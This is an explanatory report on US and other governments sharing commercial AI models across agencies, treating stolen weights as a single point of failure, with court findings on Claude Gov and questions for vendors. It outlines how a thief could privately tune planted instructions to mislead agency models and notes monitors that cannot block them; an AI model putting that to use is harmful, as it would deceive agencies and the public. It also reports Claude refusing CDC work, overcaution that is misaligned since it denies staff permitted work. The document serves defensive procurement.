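# Shared commercial AI models in civilian, government and defense use as a single point of failure

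## How the public, civilian agencies and the military came to use the same AI models

Government offices in the United States and a growing number of other countries do part of their daily work with the commercial AI models that the public uses at home. Four American developers appear throughout the US record: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok), which is now part of the rocket company SpaceX. All four sell to consumers and to public bodies. An agency usually buys a government edition, a version of the commercial model or service with changes to its training, safeguards, hosting or terms. This gives officials capable tools quickly and often cheaply. But many agencies come to depend on the same technology from one company, and a thief who copied it could privately study a system that all of them rely on.

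### What the weights are, and how one model serves many customers

A large language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts what text should come next. The calculation uses billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and some of the largest models have a trillion or more. The developer sets the weights through training, which involves running enormous quantities of text through the calculation, measuring how far each prediction is from the words that actually followed, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Further rounds of training, using human ratings or tasks whose answers a computer can check, teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. After training, the weights stay fixed. Anyone who has them, along with a fairly small amount of software to carry out the calculation, can run and study the model without its developer.

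The weights are also an ordinary file. At two bytes each, a trillion of them take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Copying them doesn't require the expensive hardware needed to run a model of that size.

Customers of a commercial service almost never receive the file containing the model's weights. The developer, or a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, loads it onto servers with specialised chips. A user's question travels over the network to one of these servers, where software adds the developer's standing instructions and any documents the user has attached. The server calculates a probability for each possible next word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Safeguards, the filters and monitors that check the model's inputs and outputs, are programs separate from the weights.

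Answering a request does not change the model's weights. A server that has just helped a student with an essay can then help a procurement officer with a tender, and it can work on many people's requests at once. The company can meet more demand by loading the same weights onto more servers, which is how one trained model comes to serve millions of people and dozens of agencies. A government customer may get its own servers, logins and logs, and a promise about its data. For instance, the military version of ChatGPT keeps data within its own environment and OpenAI does not train on that data, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*. Such measures keep customers' information separate but do not by themselves give customers different weights.

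### How US agencies adopted commercial models

The national security agencies adopted commercial AI models early. Anthropic made Claude available to US intelligence agencies through an Amazon marketplace in June 2024. That November, it announced a partnership with Amazon and Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, to offer Claude in a Palantir environment cleared for Secret data. The Department of Defense (DoD), which the executive branch has also called the Department of War since September 2025, went on to use Claude to analyse intelligence data through a Palantir system named Maven (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the department's research and engineering, later called this arrangement a mistake. He told reporters at a September conference that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on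 one model" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He worried that a sole supplier might fall behind its competitors. He was not talking about theft, but the dependence is the same in either case.

In July 2025 the US Defense Department expanded its AI purchases, choosing Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI for contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the department did not specify the missions, though it had earlier named intelligence analysis and logistics among the areas where it wanted AI. xAI responded by launching a government product line, Grok for Government.

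Civilian agencies got low-priced access a few weeks later through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the federal government. In August 2025 GSA announced that agencies could have ChatGPT for a dollar each for a year. Anthropic offered Claude for a dollar, Google priced its government version of Gemini at 47 cents per agency, and in September xAI offered Grok for 42 cents. These introductory prices removed most of the budget argument against trying a model. GSA also opened USAi, a portal where agencies can test several companies' models side by side without arranging their own contracts and hosting. The first selection included models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, though GSA removed Anthropic in February 2026 during that company's dispute with DoD. Individual departments also made larger commitments, such as the Department of Health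 and Human Services, which offered ChatGPT to its employees in September 2025.

The military's equivalent for everyday work is GenAI.mil. It opened in December 2025 with only Gemini and more than three million potential users among service members, civilian employees and contractors. Officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow. A dispute over contract terms kept Claude out, and the other two arrived on August 31, 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. All three are cleared for the most sensitive grade of unclassified data. Their names show that they are related to the public products. In April the department added Gemini for Government 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash, according to Salcedo (2026) in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*, and both version numbers come from Google's public range. The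 Department of War advertised the OpenAI edition, ChatGPT Mil, as bringing "a familiar commercial experience" to planning, policy, logistics and administrative work.

Older tools are also moving onto the platform. In June 2026 the Department of War moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for policy documents, to GenAI.mil so that all employees could find it in one place.

### How many people use them, and what runs on classified networks

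Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly, although officials have not always counted the same thing. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* put the number of unique users above one million two months after launch. The total reached 1.3 million by May and was 1.7 million when ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform. These totals include anyone who has ever tried it. In June, Michael told an audience that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 users in December, according to DefenseScoop (2026). That daily figure is hard to accept because the department's own count of everyone who had ever used GenAI.mil was 1.6 million at about the same time, so nearly all of them would have had to log in every day.

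The latest figure for GenAI.mil is more than two million users in a single week. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed it to a top DoD official in late September. If the figure counts distinct people, it is roughly two thirds of a workforce of three million, and it exceeds the running total from three weeks before. For comparison with public use, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million in October 2025.

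Classified networks are harder to describe. On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on networks for information up to Secret and a tier above that. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the companies as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Agreements with eight companies do not necessarily mean that eight independent models are in service. Several of the companies are better known for chips or cloud hosting, and Reflection, a startup, had not publicly released a model when Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defense secretary in July. Warren (2026) also complained that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use". Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) said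 it was not clear in May how the department would use the new tools.

Michael's remarks in September are better evidence of which models are in use. He said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude by then, including everything on Maven, and that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. Vincent's account therefore indicates that OpenAI's and xAI's models are in use on Maven. For Google, the May announcement establishes only an agreement to deploy. Prensa Libre reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October.

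### Other governments, the same developers

Governments outside the United States are working with largely the same companies. The British government signed agreements with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. In January 2026 it announced that Anthropic would help build an assistant for GOV.UK, its public services website, starting with advice for job seekers. Estonia arranged with OpenAI in 2025 to bring a version of ChatGPT into its secondary schools. In Germany, the software company SAP and OpenAI announced a service for public employees, planned for 2026, which an SAP subsidiary would run in German data centres on Microsoft technology. The German plan separates the running of the model from its American developer more than the British and Estonian arrangements do, but it still relies on OpenAI's models.

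### Why governments buy instead of building

Capability is the reason officials give most often. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) argues that the people defending a country should have the best tools available. Michael makes the more practical argument that the lead among developers changes every month or so, and a department that can buy from several of them can switch to whichever is ahead. Staff also notice differences between the models. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that one defense official prefers Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text.

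Officials also compare the AI tools they have at work with those they can buy privately, and sometimes prefer the latter. One told Vincent of paying for Claude at home and finishing in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not allow that official to build agents or connect the model to an inbox. The department, however, counts "hundreds of thousands of agents" on the platform. The official and the department may mean different things by "agent", which can refer to either a saved set of instructions or a program that acts on its own. By this account, one person was using two developers' products for the same kind of work, one at home and the other at the office.

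Cost also favors buying access to a commercial model over training one. A developer spends heavily to train a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, and recovers the money from a very large number of customers. An agency that trained its own would bear the whole cost for thousands of users, or at most a few million, and would have to pay again for each new generation. By comparison, a price of a dollar a year is negligible, and even the 2025 defense contracts, each capped at $200 million, buy access to work that the developer was going to do anyway.

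Another reason for using commercial models was speed. Doug Matty, then DoD's chief digital and AI officer, justified the 2025 awards by saying that commercially available products would accelerate the use of advanced AI across the department. That has been only partly true. GenAI.mil reached a million people in two months. But work on a version of ChatGPT suitable for sensitive unclassified data began in February 2026, and it didn't appear until the end of August, though an OpenAI official had expected to deploy it in early July. Six or seven months is slow for a product the public already had, though probably much faster than building a comparable one. There is less evidence for the department's claim that the platform has cut many tasks "from months to days". Its May announcement gave counts of users, prompts and agents, which, as Warren objected, measure how much people use the tools and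 not how well the tools work.

### One model as a single point of failure

Each of these purchases can be sensible for the agency that makes it, but together they can leave many agencies dependent on the same models, which no agency chose. Security specialists use the word monoculture, borrowed from farming, for many organisations relying on the same or closely similar technology. A field planted with one variety of potato is efficient, but a blight that suits that variety can spread through the whole crop. A single point of failure is a narrower idea, meaning a component whose failure or compromise affects every system that relies on it. The usual examples are components that stop working, such as a building's only power supply. If someone steals a model's weights, however, the developer still has its copy, the service keeps running, and the agencies may have no sign that anything has happened.

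Stolen weights let attackers practise on their own machines. On the public service, the developer can log suspicious requests, limit their number and close the account. With a private copy, attackers can make as many attempts as their hardware allows and examine the model's calculations directly to find inputs that lead to wrong or harmful answers. The weights do not contain any agency's files or conversations unless the developer trained on them. To reach an agency's model, attackers still need a way to feed it text. One way is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model will process so that the model follows them.

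Suppose a tax office uses one company's model to sort taxpayers' letters, a hospital system uses it to summarise referrals, and a military staff uses it to condense suppliers' reports. A thief who copies the model's weights once can use that private copy to search for wording that misleads the model, then plant the wording in a letter, a referral and a supplier's report. Whether it works in all three places depends on how similar the three versions of the model are and what safeguards each organisation has added.

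## Finding out what a government edition shares with the public model

A product's name doesn't reliably show how closely it resembles the public model. "ChatGPT Mil" could be the public model on a military server or a model that OpenAI has retrained for military work. Someone who had stolen the public model's weights would find the first easier to attack. To find out which it is, a buyer has to ask about each layer of the product: the base weights, any fine-tuning (further training that adjusts an existing model for a purpose), the system prompt, the safeguards, the hosting, the usage terms and the release schedule.

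### Which differences would get in an attacker's way

A thief who has the public model's weights might plant a paragraph in a supplier's report to make the model leave the supplier's debts out of its summary. To write it, the thief can calculate how each small change to the paragraph affects the probability of the desired summary, keep the changes that help and repeat this thousands of times. A government edition with the same weights will make the same calculation on the same text. It picks its words partly by chance, so the paragraph may not work every time, but the thief can estimate the success rate in advance. Training the government model separately, from a different starting point, would hinder the thief more than any other change to the model itself, because the thief could no longer test the paragraph on an exact copy.

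Fine-tuning changes a model less, since it starts from finished weights and adjusts them using far fewer examples than the original training did. Some methods change all the weights slightly, while others leave the original weights unchanged and add a small set of new ones. Either way, the edition keeps most of what the public model learned, and attacks prepared on a base model often still work on its fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning a model to ignore planted instructions could make the thief's paragraph less effective, but there is little reason to expect that from training in Arabic or in military vocabulary.

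The model processes the system prompt (its standing instructions) together with the user's text, so a paragraph that the thief has tuned to one system prompt may fail under another. This is weak protection, because the thief can test paragraphs against hundreds of plausible system prompts and keep the wording that works under most of them.

Safeguards outside the model can offer more protection because they are not in the stolen model file. A filter that screens incoming documents or withholds suspicious answers can stop an attack that would have worked on the model alone, and the thief cannot practise against the filter privately without stealing it too. A monitor that only keeps records cannot stop the attack, though it gives investigators evidence afterwards. Some government editions have fewer safeguards than the public service, which makes them easier to attack.

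Moving a model to government servers leaves its weaknesses in place. Hosting can limit whether an outsider's text reaches the model and whether a misled model can send information out. These limits help a good deal if the model sees only documents the agency's own staff wrote, but less if it reads taxpayers' letters or intercepted messages. Each additional site that holds the weights is also another place they could be stolen from.

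Usage terms bind the customer, not someone who steals the model. They affect risk only indirectly, because an agency allowed to use a model for more sensitive work has more to lose when someone misleads the model.

The weights a thief needs depend on the release schedule. If an agency still runs last year's version after the public has moved to a newer one, the newer weights are similar to the agency's model but not identical. A thief who took last year's weights has an exact match until the agency replaces that version.

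### What a court record shows about Claude Gov

Claude Gov has the fullest public description of any of these editions because of a lawsuit. In February and March 2026, the president and the defense secretary ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the secretary designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and on August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in its favour. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputed. Most of the technical facts come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business. The government did not rebut his account and relied on part of it, so it is better evidence than a sales page, but it is not an independent examination of the model.

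DoD has used Claude Gov, a set of dedicated models for national security users, since March 2025. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Anthropic described a custom fine-tuned version of Claude for classified networks. When it announced the models in June 2025, Anthropic said they were intended to refuse less often when handling classified material, understand intelligence and defense documents better, and be more proficient in languages important to national security. By the company's account, the weights are derived from those of public Claude but differ from them. Anthropic did not say in the announcement which version it started from, how much the fine-tuning changed the weights, or whether any of the training dealt with planted instructions.

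The court found that commercial Claude has three layers of protection and that Claude Gov keeps some of them. The layers are training that makes the model follow human intentions more reliably, safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score and records it. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene or affect the model's behaviour. It would therefore not stop an attack that got past the model's training, although DoD or its contractors may have added their own filters. The scores would help only if someone on the government side read them and a planted instruction scored high enough to stand out.

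Anthropic's role on DoD systems ends when it hands the model to the department or a main contractor. After that it cannot view the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The department argued the opposite in March, when Emil Michael's memorandum warned that the company could disable or change Claude during a military operation, but the government later backed away from that claim. Anthropic's lack of access helps after a theft, because someone who breaks into the company cannot reach the department's running copy from there, but it also prevents Anthropic from sending out a quick repair. The deployed model does not change until a new one replaces it, so until then stolen weights would still accurately show how it behaves.

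DoD and the cloud companies test every new Claude model before the department approves it. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with baselines and people's responses. These tests are a good way to measure how well a model does its job, but they may not reveal a weakness it shares with public Claude, because an ordinary test prompt is unlikely to contain the odd wording that a thief has spent weeks refining.

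The usage terms also differ. By January 2026 the policy for DoD had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court described these limits as purely contractual, with no technical means for Anthropic to enforce them. In a public statement during the dispute, Anthropic called the two prohibitions "safeguards". A buyer should check whether a vendor uses that word for contractual or technical limits, since a contractual promise cannot filter a document. The permission to analyse foreign intelligence is the term most relevant to a theft, because foreigners write much of that material and some of them could plant instructions in it.

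### How the CDC came to meet refusals

Some agencies have used the commercial model itself. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using general commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The government's lawyers later cited the refusals repeatedly in the Anthropic case. According to the court, Claude refused the prompts because the CDC did not have a tailored Claude Gov model. After learning of the problem, Anthropic worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

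Her order does not describe the refused prompts, but they may have been questions about dangerous pathogens. A disease agency has to ask such questions, and developers make public models refuse some of them because the answers could help someone build a weapon.

The refusals suggested that CDC staff were using the same model as the public. If so, an attacker who stole that model's weights would also have had the CDC's model, and the solution to the refusals may not have changed this. If a refusal comes from a filter, the supplier can relax the filter for one customer without changing the weights. If it comes from training, the supplier may be able to reduce it with new instructions in the system prompt, or may have to provide a different model. The published facts do not show which of these happened at the CDC.

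Other civilian staff have also used public versions. An employee of the Food and Drug Administration told NOTUS, a news outlet, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was by far the most useful AI tool at the agency for scientific and regulatory work. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* noted that government customers could already get Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic also sold all three models to businesses.

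The product names are also confusing. The court recorded an August 2025 agreement to deliver "Claude Gov" to all three branches of government, but Anthropic had announced in June that only people working in classified environments could use it. The Department of Veterans Affairs referred to "Claude for Government" and the Department of Health and Human Services to "enterprise Claude". An official who finds one of these names in a contract still has to ask which weights the agency is running.

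### Telling new hosting from new weights

ChatGPT Gov is the clearest example of an edition that changes the hosting but not the weights. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) offered agencies GPT-4o, then its flagship public model, to run in their own space on Microsoft's Azure cloud under OpenAI's usual usage policies. This was meant to help agencies meet their own security and privacy rules, and OpenAI mentioned no special training. On that description, anyone who stole GPT-4o's weights would also have had the agencies' model. OpenAI has released many models since, so an agency using ChatGPT Gov today would need to check which one it has.

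It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT Mil shares its weights with the public model. OpenAI called it a custom version of ChatGPT with safeguards "at the model and platform level", which fits either retrained or unchanged weights. A defense official told Nextgov that engineers had built it "to be separate from the commercial model". But the official had just explained that sensitive data cannot go into a commercial model and needs a separate environment, so the remark may well refer to the hosting. A former official's description of preparing models for GenAI.mil also supports this reading. The work included finding computing power, keeping track of users and their security conditions, compiling data for the model and anticipating users' requests. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, builds the environment, and the National Security Agency looks for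 ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. None of this requires retraining, so the months of preparation before the August launch are not evidence of new weights.

An answer about ChatGPT Mil would also not establish what OpenAI supplies for classified work. Oliverio (2026) pointed out that GenAI.mil is separate from the classified AI the department is developing for combat operations.

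Launch coverage of Gemini for Government and Grok for Government deals mainly with features and clearances. Nextgov reported that the GenAI.mil version of Gemini has additional security functions but did not describe them. Its public version numbers suggest that it shares a base with the public model. Grok for Government, branded Starshield AI, has reasoning modes called auto, fast and expert, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Those labels describe how a user operates the product, so they are even weaker evidence about its weights than version numbers are. Names in general are weak evidence because a company can change a model without renaming it, and vice versa.

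More information is available about usage terms. A January 2026 memorandum from the defense secretary required "any lawful use" language in every DoD contract for AI services. Google and OpenAI have agreed to let the department use their models for any lawful government purpose, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'*.

The table brings the layers together. "Vendor" marks a developer's statement, "court" a fact from the August order, "DoD" an official statement, and "press" a news report. "Undisclosed" means that the developer didn't mention the point when it announced the edition. "Ask" marks a question for Google or xAI that the launch coverage doesn't answer but their technical documents may.

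| Layer | Claude Gov | ChatGPT Gov | ChatGPT Mil | Gemini for Government | Grok for Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Vendor: derived from Claude. Undisclosed: which version | Vendor: GPT-4o at launch | Undisclosed | DoD: public version numbers. Ask whether the weights match | Ask |
| Fine-tuning | Vendor: yes, for national security work. Undisclosed: how much | Vendor: none announced | Undisclosed | Ask | Ask |
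| System prompt | Undisclosed | Undisclosed. Vendor: staff can build custom versions | Undisclosed. DoD: staff can build custom versions | Ask | Ask. DoD: staff can customise workspaces |
| Safeguards | Court: some commercial protections, and a monitor that cannot intervene | Undisclosed | Vendor: at model and platform level. Undisclosed: what they block | Press: extra security functions. Ask which | Ask |
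| Hosting | Court: DoD or its contractors deploy it, and Anthropic has no access afterwards | Vendor: the agency's own Azure cloud | Vendor: authorised government cloud | DoD: GenAI.mil | DoD: GenAI.mil |
| Usage terms | Court: fewer restrictions than the commercial policy, with two prohibitions kept | Vendor: OpenAI's usual policies | Vendor: all lawful uses | Press: any lawful government purpose | Court: DoD policy requires "any lawful use" terms. Ask for the contract |
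| Release schedule | Court: testing before each new model. Undisclosed: the delay | Undisclosed | Press: work began in February 2026, launch in August. DoD: more features to follow | DoD: 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash added in April 2026 | DoD: launched in August 2026. Ask about later versions |

The public record has the most information about hosting and usage terms, which do the least to weaken the thief's paragraph. It has the least information about the weights, probably partly because buyers have had to settle where their data goes and what they may do with the product before signing a contract, and have had less cause to ask where the model came from. Even Impact Level 5 (IL5), the clearance that Vincent reported for all three editions on GenAI.mil, concerns hosting security and does not establish that an edition has its own weights.

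### What to ask the vendor

A buyer should ask the developer these questions, even when the contract is with a cloud company or a contractor such as Palantir, because a reseller may not know the answers. Someone responsible for the model should answer in writing and specify the exact version. The answers should also be dated, because the next release can make them wrong.

| Question | An adequate answer | An answer that leaves the matter open |
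|---|---|---|
| Which trained model did this edition start from, and which public products use the same base? | The developer's internal version name and a list of the public products | "It is separate from the commercial model" |
| How have you changed the weights since? | The purpose of the training, whether it changed all the weights or added a small set, and whether it covered planted instructions | "It is tailored to your mission" |
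| Do attacks prepared on the public model's weights work on this edition? | Success rates with the safeguards on and off, plus the method, version and date of the test | "It passed the same safety testing as all our models" |
| Which safeguards can block a prompt or an answer, and which only keep records? | A list that names who runs each one and who reads the records | "There are protections at every level" |
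| Who writes the system prompt, and who can change it? | The text itself, or access to it for the agency's security staff | "We configure it for government use" |
| Who holds copies of these weights? | Every company and hosting environment with a copy, including any that serve the public | "Your data never leaves the government cloud" |
| Which version will we run, and how will it differ from the public one over time? | A dated record of versions, notice before each change and a retirement date for the old model | "You will always have our latest technology" |

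The answer about the government cloud is the easiest to mistake for a good one because it may be true and important for privacy. But it concerns the agency's files, not the model's weights. If the same weights also serve the public from other data centres, a thief can steal them there without accessing the government's systems.

If the developer regards some of these details as trade secrets, the buyer can ask for an independent assessor, bound to secrecy, to inspect the records and report the conclusions. The assessor can easily check a claim that two editions have identical weights by computing a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that depends on every number in it, and comparing the two. Matching fingerprints confirm the claim, but a mismatch doesn't show that the editions differ substantially, because changing one weight out of a trillion gives a completely different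 fingerprint. To test a claim that an edition is substantially different, the assessor would have to measure how far its weights have moved from the public ones and, more usefully, check whether attacks prepared on the public weights also work against it.

An agency without that access can still compare the two products by giving both the same few hundred prompts, with randomness set as low as the settings allow. Near-identical answers suggest that the products use the same or closely related weights. Different answers are harder to interpret, because a new system prompt or filter can cause them even if the model is unchanged.

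Anthropic's public description of Claude Gov only partly answers the question about changes to the weights, since it gives the purpose of the training but not its extent. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT Gov at launch answered the question about the base fairly well. Where a vendor gives no adequate answer, the agency should record the edition as sharing the public model's weights until it learns otherwise. If that turns out to be wrong, the agency will have done some unnecessary preparation. An agency that wrongly assumes its edition is separate could leave it running after a theft of the public model, believing that the theft did not affect it.

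## Mapping which agencies depend on which model

Good answers from a vendor cover one product at one agency. To see how many agencies a single theft could affect, an overseer needs the same answers for all of them. The closest thing the US government has to such a record is the AI use-case inventory, a list of AI uses that most federal agencies must publish every year. It records what agencies do with AI and how they manage the risks, so anyone who wants to know which models they depend on has to infer that from the uses.

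### Who files, and what they have to report

President Trump created the inventories in December 2020 with Executive Order 13960, and Congress later wrote them into law in the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, kept the requirement in its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) specified what agencies had to enter. Agencies had to file by December 22, 2025, and post a public version by January 28, 2026.

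DoD and the intelligence agencies do not submit entries to the AI inventory. Other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system, along with most basic and applied research. Unlike the intelligence agencies, DoD must still tell OMB when it waives a risk-management rule for a particular AI system, but these notices do not list all the systems it runs. GenAI.mil, Maven and the models on classified networks are therefore all missing from the inventory.

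An ordinary entry has up to 23 fields, and a deployed use that the agency considers high-impact has nine more about testing, monitoring and appeals. The most useful fields for tracing a model are the type of AI, the stage of development, the system's outputs, the vendor's name, and the name of the system that holds an authority to operate (ATO). An ATO is an agency's own decision to accept the risk of running a system. No field asks for the model or its version. The closest is a free-text description of the data used to train or test "the model(s)", where an agency could name the model but does not have to.

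OMB also lets an agency report each of 20 common uses only once, however many offices do it, unless the use is high-impact. These uses include drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code. Small agencies filled in a form with columns for the commercial product and the approximate number of licences. One example is *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) from OSHRC, a commission that hears workplace safety disputes. In its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), the International Trade Commission (USITC) reported using Microsoft 365 Copilot for first drafts, with between 1 and 100 users.

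At a large department, the same kind of inventory entry could cover a chatbot available to every employee, so the most widely shared dependence can take up the least space in the inventory. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

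### What the 2025 inventory contains

OMB's consolidated file for 2025 has 3,611 entries. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the number of agencies at 56, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 41. They also reported different growth since 2024, 105% and 69% respectively, because they started from different totals for that year. Some of the growth came from changes in reporting rather than greater use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 because, its spokeswoman told FedScoop, the agency had begun to include research and development.

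Fewer than half of the entries describe AI in use. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of OMB's file, lists 1,040 deployed uses and 440 pilots. Agencies had retired or were still planning most of the rest, and they gave no stage for more than 300.

Agencies classify each entry by type of AI, so an analyst could count the generative ones, but the published breakdowns are only by agency, topic, stage and risk. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, did count them for the year before. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports 1,110 AI uses at 11 agencies in 2024, of which 282, or about a quarter, were generative, up from 32 of 571 in 2023. The share has probably risen since, given how many agencies bought chatbots in the second half of 2025.

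AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* shows that agencies filled in the vendor field for 115 of the 445 high-impact entries, or 26%. At least 11 of those 115 contain a placeholder such as "AI Service Provider" or "Law Enforcement Sensitive". Agencies named OpenAI in four entries and did not name Anthropic, Google or xAI in any. More than four high-impact uses may run on these companies' models, because Palantir, Microsoft and other suppliers on the list build products on models they get from other companies.

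Searching the whole file for product names turns up more. Government Executive found 102 uses of some version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 mentions of Claude, most of them at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. The Claude figure is a minimum for one model family, meaning all models derived from the same trained base. The Copilot figure is harder to assign to a family, because Microsoft has built Copilot mainly on OpenAI's models but offers Anthropic's in some versions.

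GAO had already found problems with the inventories in 2023, when it reviewed those of 23 large civilian agencies and recommended that 15 agencies add required information and bring their data into line with OMB's guidance. Brookings found similar faults in the newer data. Some agencies had listed programming languages such as R as AI uses, and some had entered the same tool several times for different offices. Others had no permanent identifiers, so Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years by agency and name. A simple count of entries will therefore overstate dependence on some products and miss it for others.

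### From a list of uses to a map of models

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported 238 uses of AI. Five of those entries show how an analyst could map which agencies depend on which model from such a list.

The first step is to group entries that describe the same product. Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app, appears twice, once for Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and once for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). CBP listed NEC as the vendor. ICE said that it uses NEC's technology through CBP and has no contract with the company, so an official who searched only ICE's contracts would have missed the connection. The two entries become one product with two users. That product does not count toward the total for language models, because face matching is a different kind of AI from a chatbot.

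Next, the analyst traces each remaining product to its model. Sometimes the product's name identifies the model family, as with Gemini for Google Workspace, which GSA lists among its own uses. The Social Security Administration listed "Microsoft / OpenAI" as the vendor of a tool that helps with disability assessments, which identifies the developer but not the model version. One entry can also involve several model families. GSA's USAi offers other agencies a choice of models, so the analyst has to ask each of those agencies which one it picked. For CBP Translate, DHS named five contractors, including Deloitte, but no translation engine. Those contractors may only have assembled or maintained the app, so their names are not enough to identify the model.

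Models inside contractors' software are harder to find, and they are the hardest part of the DHS example. ICE uses generative AI to sort online tips and to pull addresses out of criminal records. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* and *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* both list Palantir as the vendor and describe the models as "commercially available large language models". For the tip tool, DHS added that nobody had trained the models further on agency data. That makes it more likely that other customers use the same weights, but it does not identify the models. Palantir has worked with several developers, including Anthropic, so it would be unsafe to guess whose models these are.

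The analyst then marks what each system can read and do, because this decides how much harm a misled model could cause.

| DHS entry | Supplier reported | What it reads | What it produces | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify (CBP and ICE) | NEC | Photographs of faces | Possible identity matches | Not a language model |
| CBP Translate | Five contractors | Conversations with travellers | Translations | Unknown |
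| ICE tip processing | Palantir | Tips sent in online | A summary and a suggested case category | Unknown, commercial |
| ICE address extraction | Palantir | Rap sheets, warrants and ICE databases | Addresses for officers to review | Unknown, commercial |

The two Palantir tools carry different risks. Anyone can write to a tip line, so an outsider could easily feed that model planted instructions. The model can only suggest categories from a fixed list, which limits the damage, but it could still make an urgent tip look routine. An outsider would find it much harder to plant text in a warrant, but the address tool works with ICE's enforcement records, and its mistakes could send officers to the wrong address if the people reviewing the leads did not catch them.

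The last step is to count the systems in each model family, giving a range because so many are unknown. The low figure includes only systems that the analyst has traced to the family, and the high figure adds every system that might belong to it. In this example, the low figure is zero for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and the high figure for each is two, or three if CBP Translate also runs on a large language model. Because the range is the same for every developer, it doesn't help decide whom to warn after a theft, but it does show where to ask. A single inquiry to Palantir could settle two of the three unknowns, and would probably also identify the model family behind a third Palantir tool, a coding assistant that FedScoop found in the inventory. The ATO field helps because it lists the systems involved, Case Management & Analytics and Palantir Federal Cloud Service, and each should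 have an official responsible for it.

Entries on the map need dates, as vendors' answers do. In June 2025, Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) described StateChat, the State Department's internal chatbot, as running on technology from Palantir and Microsoft. By early 2026 it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that the department switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and kept the chatbot's name after the president ordered agencies on February 27 to drop Anthropic. A map drawn in January would have listed StateChat under Anthropic, but less than two weeks after the order it belonged under OpenAI. An annual inventory can't keep up with such changes, which is one reason agencies had to search their own systems for Claude that spring.

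### Bills of materials for software and for AI

Software buyers had a similar problem before AI. A commercial program can contain hundreds of components that other people wrote, and a customer who hears of a flaw in one of them needs to know which programs include it. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of those components. In 2021 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency defined the minimum contents as each component's supplier, name, version, other identifiers and relationship to the other components, along with who compiled the list and when. An agency that has these lists for all its software can search them for a component in minutes.

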